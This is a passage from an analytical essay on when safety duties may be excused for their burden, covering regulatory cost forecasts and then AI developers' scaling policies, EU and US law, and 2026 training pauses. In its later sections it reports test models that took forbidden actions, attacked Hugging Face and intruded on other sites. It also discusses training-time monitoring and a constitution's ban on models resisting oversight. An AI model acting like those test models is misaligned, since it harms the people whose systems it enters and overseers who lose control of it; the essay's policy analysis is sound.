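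Simpson argues that such counts do not prove bias. Suppose that nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. The average is $100 million, so that is the right forecast for each rule, but it will be too high nine times out of ten. Simpson ran a statistical test on 18 rules with usable figures and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average. A test on so few rules could easily miss a moderate bias. Some individual forecasts were far off, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to eleven times that figure.

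Errors of that size can lead an employer to misjudge whether a safety law requires a precaution. For example, an employer who need not spend more than £360,000 on the machine guard may refuse to buy it because he estimates that it will cost £400,000. If it would have cost £300,000, he has left 50 workers exposed to a danger that the law required him to remove.

### Why forecasts run high or low

Companies and regulators often fail to foresee cheaper ways of complying. A firm estimating the cost of a proposed rule will usually price equipment already on sale, since it makes little sense to pay engineers to find something better before the rule is final. Regulators do the same because they may have to convince a court that compliance is possible. The working paper version of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) gives an extreme example. Officials considering a limit on a toxic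 chemical in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers found other ways to meet it and destroyed three.

Companies also have a motive to exaggerate. In 1994 the car industry said that a Californian emissions standard would cost $788 a car, while the state's regulator forecast $114. The regulator later put the actual cost at $83. Simpson mentions a study of 12 rules in which 11 of the industry forecasts were more than double the later figure. Regulators get much of their information from companies, so exaggeration can affect official forecasts too.

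Even if nobody exaggerates, underestimates of a burden are more likely to be corrected than overestimates. If a regulator forgets half the factories that a rule will affect, their owners will complain, but no one has much reason to point out that it counted factories twice. Agencies also tend to soften a rule before adopting it, and do not always reduce the cost estimate to match.

Cost forecasts are too low when a substitute works worse than expected. The EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost farmers $135 million. It correctly predicted which products they would use instead, but overestimated how well those products would protect potatoes. A virus then spread through the crop, and it alone may have caused more than $100 million in losses. The EPA let farmers in some places use aldicarb again. Forecasts may also leave out costs that are hard to measure, such as the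 time managers spend on a rule.

Forecasters' interests also matter. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's public infrastructure, is said to have deliberately underestimated what his projects would cost so that legislators would approve them. Once construction had begun, he asked for more. A company that wants to avoid a safety rule has a motive to overstate the burden of complying. It therefore makes more sense to ask what the person reporting a burden stands to gain, and how similar estimates turned out, than to halve every reported burden.

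### Burden of proof and incentives to report honestly

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. It should usually fall on the person who claims an exception, as it did on the mine owner in *Edwards*, because that person can present the invoices far more easily than anyone else could reconstruct them, and because other people often suffer if the claim is false.

Proving that a requirement is too burdensome can itself be a burden. A baker probably can't hire an economist to show that a ventilation system is too expensive, as a supermarket chain can. Outside checks can also deter people. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use mechanical presses that start automatically when a sensor detects that the operator's hands are clear. It expected this to save industry about $182 million a year, for at most $77 million in costs, but it required an outside body to certify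 each press. By 1994 hardly any factory had adopted the system. The Office of Technology Assessment thought certification was a serious obstacle, though competing sensors that didn't need it had also taken some of the market. A sensible authority would ask for less proof when the applicant is small and a mistake would do little harm.

Regulators can also change what a company gains by exaggerating. If a regulator plans to set a fee per ton of pollution based on what companies say cleanup costs them, they will report low costs so that a low fee seems sufficient. If it plans to issue tradable permits instead, they will report high costs so that it issues more of them. Harrington and colleagues mention a scheme that the economist Evan Kwerel designed in 1977, which combines fees and permits so that companies do best by telling the truth. This works only where companies can be allowed to pay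 instead of complying, and nobody would let a mine owner pay to leave a roof unsupported.

The law can also provide for mistaken cost estimates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* notes that regulations often allow exceptions if compliance proves much more expensive than expected. It also suggests that rules become stricter automatically if compliance turns out to be cheap. A company that exaggerated its costs would then not keep its advantage for long. But both approaches require someone to measure the actual cost, which seldom happens. Simpson found usable figures for only one EPA rule.

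### Four ways to decide on exceptions

Suppose a rule allows exceptions for people who would find it too burdensome. People bound by the rule could judge their own cases, with or without having to explain their decisions, or an authority could decide. The rule could also be changed to allow no exceptions.

| Arrangement | Who can correct a mistaken claim | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | Nobody, unless the case later goes to court | Emergencies and small stakes |
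| The agent decides and must publish reasons | Anyone who can test the reasons and respond | Repeated decisions by organisations |
| An authority decides on application | The authority, with help from anyone it hears | Heavy burdens that can wait for a decision |
| No exceptions | Nobody needs to, since no claim is heard | Grave dangers where real hardship is rare |

A walker at a flooded river has nobody to ask whether the current is too strong to cross, so he has to decide for himself. Most everyday exceptions are like this, and a formal procedure for judging them would be more trouble than the mistakes it prevented. But a company that saves money each time it excuses itself from a requirement is poorly placed to judge its own burden.

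A duty to publish reasons gives critics something to examine, and makes it harder for a company to tell its regulator that it is short of money while telling investors that its profits are high. AI companies mostly work this way when they apply their own safety policies. The bargaining experiments suggest that the duty would help more if the published reasons had to include the case against the exception, because listing weaknesses helped when a general warning did not. The duty helps less when the important figures are secret. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, says that cost data are often confidential, so outsiders cannot verify them. Publication also achieves little if critics can only complain.

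An authority has no personal stake in the exception, which is why canon lawyers told people in doubt to ask a superior. But it usually hears from the applicant and not from the people the rule protects. In 1986 the EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb, expecting peanut farmers to lose about $70 million in the first year. It then granted emergency exemptions that let many of them use paraquat, which worked so well that these farmers saved about $400,000 a year. The exemptions removed the burden, but they also reduced the ban's benefit, because paraquat harms the environment too. An authority is more likely to notice such a loss if it invites the people the rule protects to speak.

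### The case for rules without exceptions

An exception that seems harmless in one case may be ruinous if everyone with an equally good claim gets it. A town of 10,000 households might ban garden hoses during a drought. Watering a garden takes 500 litres a week, and the reservoir can spare a million. One household can truthfully say that its plants are worth £300 and that its 500 litres will make no difference. But thousands of others can say the same just as truthfully, and if more than 2,000 households water their gardens, the reservoir will start to run dry.

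This is a good argument against letting each household decide for itself. It is a weaker argument against allowing any exceptions, because the town could grant 1,500 of them to the people who would lose most, such as those who sell what they grow. But to choose those people, it would have to compare perhaps 8,000 applications, many of them exaggerated, before the plants died. A complete ban may therefore be the best rule available, even though some of the people it binds have a good case.

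Exceptions also affect how hard people try to comply. If OSHA had accepted the claim that its vinyl chloride limit was infeasible, plastics producers would have had much less reason to adopt the process that made it feasible. A gardener who expects an exemption every summer has little reason to buy a water tank. Refusing to hear claims of hardship can therefore reduce the hardship in the long run.

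Defenders of exceptions reply that a rigid rule does needless harm in cases its makers did not foresee, and that people evade rules they find unbearable. A ban on heavy lorries crossing a weak bridge may be sensible, but not if it stops a fire engine that the bridge could safely carry. The lead smelters show what can happen when an industry will not or cannot pay to meet a strict standard. Workers had respirators, but for years almost none of them worked in air that met the limit. An exemption with a deadline might have achieved more, since inspectors could have held each smelter to a date.

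Officials sometimes make exceptions even when the rules allow none. A police officer waves the fire engine across, or an inspector decides not to visit a struggling factory. The court refused Dudley and Stephens an exception, but the Crown commuted their death sentences. Such mercy prevents some of the harm rigid rules cause, but officials may grant it unequally and leave no record of their reasons.

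A legislator can avoid much of this by writing a few exceptions into the rule, each defined by facts that are easy to check. An exception such as "Fire engines answering a call may cross" leaves a driver little room to persuade himself that his own delivery is urgent enough to qualify. Narrow exceptions will still exclude some people with good claims. That is much easier to accept when the rule protects others from grave danger than when the only benefit is a tidier rule.

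## AI developers and the cost of safety commitments

AI companies have written safety policies that describe what they will do before training or releasing models that could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of the exceptions in these policies depend on what a competitor is about to release and how carefully it has built it, which is hard to check. The companies made most of these promises voluntarily, so they can also rewrite them.

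### Competitor clauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked them. Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but many people thought the pledge was unconditional.

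Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, no longer contains the pledge. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

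Three conditional commitments remain. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
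2. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
3. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost", it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

There is a large gap between the first two. Anthropic has promised no delay if it is not clearly ahead and at least one rival is careless, which is the situation that led it to rewrite the policy. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom, and it gives other people nothing to rely on.

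In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

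OpenAI and Anthropic treat doubt about their rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI's requirements stay in force if it cannot tell what a competitor has done, whereas Anthropic's first commitment does not apply if it cannot tell how close its competitors are, so it need not wait. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Since AI companies keep their plans secret, this doubt will be normal. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants the exception, as English law did with the owner of the collapsed mine.

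In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. Its reason is that one developer's precautions do much less good if the others take none, not that the precautions are too expensive. This argument has some force for theft, because a thief who wants a powerful model will go to the developer with the weakest security. It has less force when a developer's own model might break into someone's computers, since restricting that model protects the computers' owner whatever other companies do.

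### Delays, thresholds and waivers in law

Legislators also ease AI companies' duties because of the burden, usually by changing when a duty begins or whom it covers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

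The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. This is a better reason than cost alone, because a company can't follow a standard that nobody has written. But it doesn't justify suspending every requirement, since a firm can keep records of which applicants its software rejected without a European standard. The Catholic couple who could not reach a priest still had to find two witnesses. A similar approach would have kept the parts of the AI Act that companies could already carry out, instead of leaving applicants to bear the loss during the delay.

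The Commission also pointed to savings, estimating that its wider package of changes to EU digital law, which covered data protection as well as AI, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Estimates for the AI Act itself have varied widely. In 2021 the Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, but researchers whose study the Commission had used objected to the think tank's calculations. All these figures are forecasts, and forecasts of the cost of regulation have often been far too high or far too low.

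American states have preferred to use thresholds to decide which developers must comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold after lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law.

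Of the two thresholds, computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, while revenue measures how easily its developer can pay for compliance. Exempting small car makers from a safety standard is tolerable partly because they put few cars on the road, but a company with 50 employees can release an AI model that millions of people download within a week. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden", which is reasonable if it means paperwork, but not if it means the tests that show whether a model helps people to make weapons. California's law partly reflects this distinction, since developers below the revenue threshold must still report serious safety incidents.

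A company can apply safety measures even where a legal threshold does not require them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes further than the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. But OpenAI can unilaterally change the parts that go further than the law.

Federal proposals in the United States mention burden more openly. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. That phrase could mean the least expensive way of reaching a given level of safety, which hardly anyone would oppose, or whatever level of safety burdens companies least, which would require almost nothing of them. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2025, would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers of federal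 regulations. The American nuclear regulator may not grant exemptions that create an undue risk to the public, and these waivers would need an equally firm limit.

By September 2026 Congress was also considering new duties for AI developers. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. OpenAI also reportedly supports a bill, still in preparation, that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China could then take the lead.

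### What developers gave up in 2026

While legislators debated these burdens, developers took on several that no law required. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to discover and exploit flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. This is the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level, and that it had never before paused any AI development over safety.

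OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the attack, the company paused runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI does not invoke the competitor clause in the announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

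In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Later that month it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026). Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training environments in August. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that at the end of November it also halted the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January.

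| Month in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Burden it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Runs with code execution or internet tools, two weeks of reinforcement learning, its largest planned run | "Great cost and delays" |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | No figure |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A competitive cost |
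| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and six weeks of early training | "Costly delays" |

Nobody outside these companies can tell from such phrases how heavy the burden was. OpenAI did publish one estimate, for the automated systems it now uses to watch what its models do during training and testing. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That overhead is substantial, but it applies only to the monitored work. If that work made up a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

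Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of employees to safety work, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company would extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. Anthropic announced this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors had good reason to ask about delays.

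The pauses are evidence against any claim that a developer cannot afford to stop for a few weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it stopped without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The pauses are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which could drive away a company's best researchers. Most of them also came after embarrassing incidents, when carrying on would have been expensive too.

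### The duty and the danger

Whether these burdens could justify an exception depends first on what kind of duty the companies have. Some of their commitments are to help others. For example, when Anthropic publishes a safety technique that other developers can use, it helps reduce dangers it did not create, and it may fairly limit how much it spends on this.

Most of the safety commitments concern harm that a company's own models might do. Since July, according to Tahiti Infos, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test took actions their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models got onto the internet and intruded on other people's sites, so far without serious consequences. A developer whose model breaks into a stranger's computer has caused the intrusion, not merely failed to protect the stranger from it. When a criminal uses a model to write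 a virus, the developer only enables the harm, but a company that sells a dangerous tool without checking its buyers still imposes a risk on others.

AI developers also created the danger. Nobody has to build these models, and the leading developers knew when they started that the models might be dangerous. They can't treat the cost of safeguards as a misfortune, any more than an owner who built a factory on a river can treat the price of filters as one. They also helped create the competition that makes delay so damaging to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

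A company's losses get no extra weight, since it has no life of its own to protect, so the cost of a pause has to be weighed against the risk. Suppose that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and that six weeks of extra work would reduce its probability by 1 in 1,000. The delay would then prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Under the British test of gross disproportion, with a factor of 10, the company would have to accept the delay even if it cost $9 billion. These figures are invented, and the real probability might be ten times higher or lower. But a developer that wants to skip the delay would need to estimate that probability and publish the estimate, not just say that the delay is costly.

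Anthropic's third commitment fails this test. Suppose a rival has introduced a safeguard for $10 million, and the same safeguard would cost Anthropic $30 million because its systems are different. The two costs are not comparable, so the commitment lapses, even if the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The condition compares Anthropic's burden with its competitor's and leaves out the benefit to the people the safeguard would protect.

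### What rivals do

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, not that it would burden the company too much. Like Williams's chemist George, Anthropic therefore has to show that its participation reduces the danger.

The policy allows for this through what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which a company argues that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems already pose. This can be true of every developer and still mislead. Suppose four laboratories have similar models, each creating a 1% risk of catastrophe, or about 4% in all. If one withdrew its model, many of its users, including the malicious ones, would move to the other three, and the total would fall only to 3.5%. Each laboratory could then truthfully report a marginal risk of half a percentage point, and the four reports would total two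 points, about half the risk the laboratories create together. The same problem arises outside AI when several people each excuse a harm by saying that the others would cause it anyway.

Anthropic has limited its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it relies on the argument, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' precautions, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is high. Similarly, a fisher who exceeds a catch limit because others do should still support an enforceable quota. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment publicly, but its clause does not require it to campaign for better rules.

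Both companies have called for common rules. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. In November he added an outline for legislation, which includes speed limits to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters, they believe common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones.

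InfoCom reports that lawyers warn an agreement among leading laboratories to slow down could count as restricting output, which American competition law forbids. Amodei has suggested an exemption for safety, while OpenAI's head of policy thinks none is needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, suspects that the leaders' calls for stricter safety would help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. His worry is a good reason for legislators to write the rules and base them on what a model can do, but it does not justify Cohere taking fewer precautions with an equally dangerous model.

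### Who decides

Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the company's assessment of risk is adequate. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve. Requiring their approval is a sensible precaution because it brings in people who did not build the model. But the board has a duty to a company with a great deal of money at stake, and none of these people represents those who would suffer from a mistake.

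External reviewers could help. Anthropic must use at least one when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and publishes its criticisms but can't stop a release. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators now working inside the laboratories have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets.

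OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, its preferred measure of progress, which tracks how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's published values come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A competitor clause that depended on such values would raise a similar problem, because each company would judge both its own burden and its rivals' conduct.

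Courts can judge a company's conduct afterwards. Amodei argues, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that obeying an AI statute should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. A careless company would still have to pay for the damage it caused, but the victims of a company that had taken reasonable care would get nothing, unlike the dock's owners in Duluth. And no court could make a developer pay more than everything it owns, so liability cannot replace precautions against the worst cases.

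### The argument from influence

Developers can make a stronger argument than cost. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier changes how the others behave. Its safety techniques spread once it publishes them, and other companies copy practices that attract good staff. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A laboratory that paused until everyone else was careful would soon lose this influence, and it would have no advanced models whose dangers it could study.

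If the facts are as Amodei describes them, this argument can hold even against the objection that a company may not endanger people for the sake of a greater good. The nephew who kills his uncle to save five strangers sacrifices one person for others. But a developer whose participation lowers the total risk of a global catastrophe lowers it for nearly everyone, including the people its own models endanger. Those people have much less to complain about, because they are safer overall.

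The dispute is mainly about the facts. Suppose a careful laboratory's safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but it can stay competitive only by releasing a model that adds half a percentage point. It should stay in the race, since the total is 8.5%. But if its presence also speeds up the race and gives everyone less time to prepare, adding another 3 points, the total is 11.5% and it should leave. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who estimate them have careers and shares that depend on the answer, which probably affects their estimates.

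The critics' reply starts from this uncertainty. Thezvi observes that Anthropic, by racing to build more powerful systems to set an example, gives others a reason to race too. He considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them does too little good to justify a faster race. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company not in first place still has some influence, though less. If so, a company could fall back a little without losing all its influence, and the argument supports a smaller exception than "stay in the lead" suggests.

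I think the argument from influence justifies some risk, but it can't justify leaving out the precautions that the influence is supposed to spread, because a company that keeps its lead by copying its most careless rival no longer sets an example worth following. The argument is most credible when a company says in advance what it would use its lead for and then uses it that way. Anthropic's first commitment attempts this, and its delay in November was an actual use of its position, although it has never defined a "significant lead". The argument would also be easier to believe if the company said what evidence would convince it that its strategy had failed. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and thezvi replies that Amodei gives no reason to expect that the company would notice.

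### Costs in Claude's constitution

Anthropic applies a stricter standard to its model, Claude, than to itself. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and conduct it hopes to train into Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, for instance by deceiving them or trying to escape their control. Anthropic acknowledges that this can have costs, because a model that never resists human control won't resist even when it would be right to. It hopes the costs are small but allows that they may not be. It says it accepts them and wants Claude to accept them too.

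Claude's constitution rules out exceptions because people cannot yet verify an AI system's motives or how well it reasons. A model that resisted oversight only when it was sure of being right would look the same from outside as one that was wrongly sure. This is the usual argument for a rule without exceptions when the danger is grave and nobody can check the claims made for an exception. The rule would burden people who would have benefited if the model had acted. It might also burden Claude, if Claude has interests that can be burdened, which the constitution leaves open.

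The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should obey them even if it foresees that obeying now will lead to it being retrained to break one later. Claude therefore may not justify breaking a prohibition on the grounds that the prohibited act will happen anyway. Anthropic's own policy lets the company make a similar argument by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose.

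Anthropic could defend the difference by saying that people can question its directors, sue the company and read its reports, while nobody can yet inspect a model's motives with any confidence. That defence is fair to the extent that outsiders can check what the company claims about its rivals and its risks. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It still takes full responsibility for its actions, so it does not offer the competition as an excuse.
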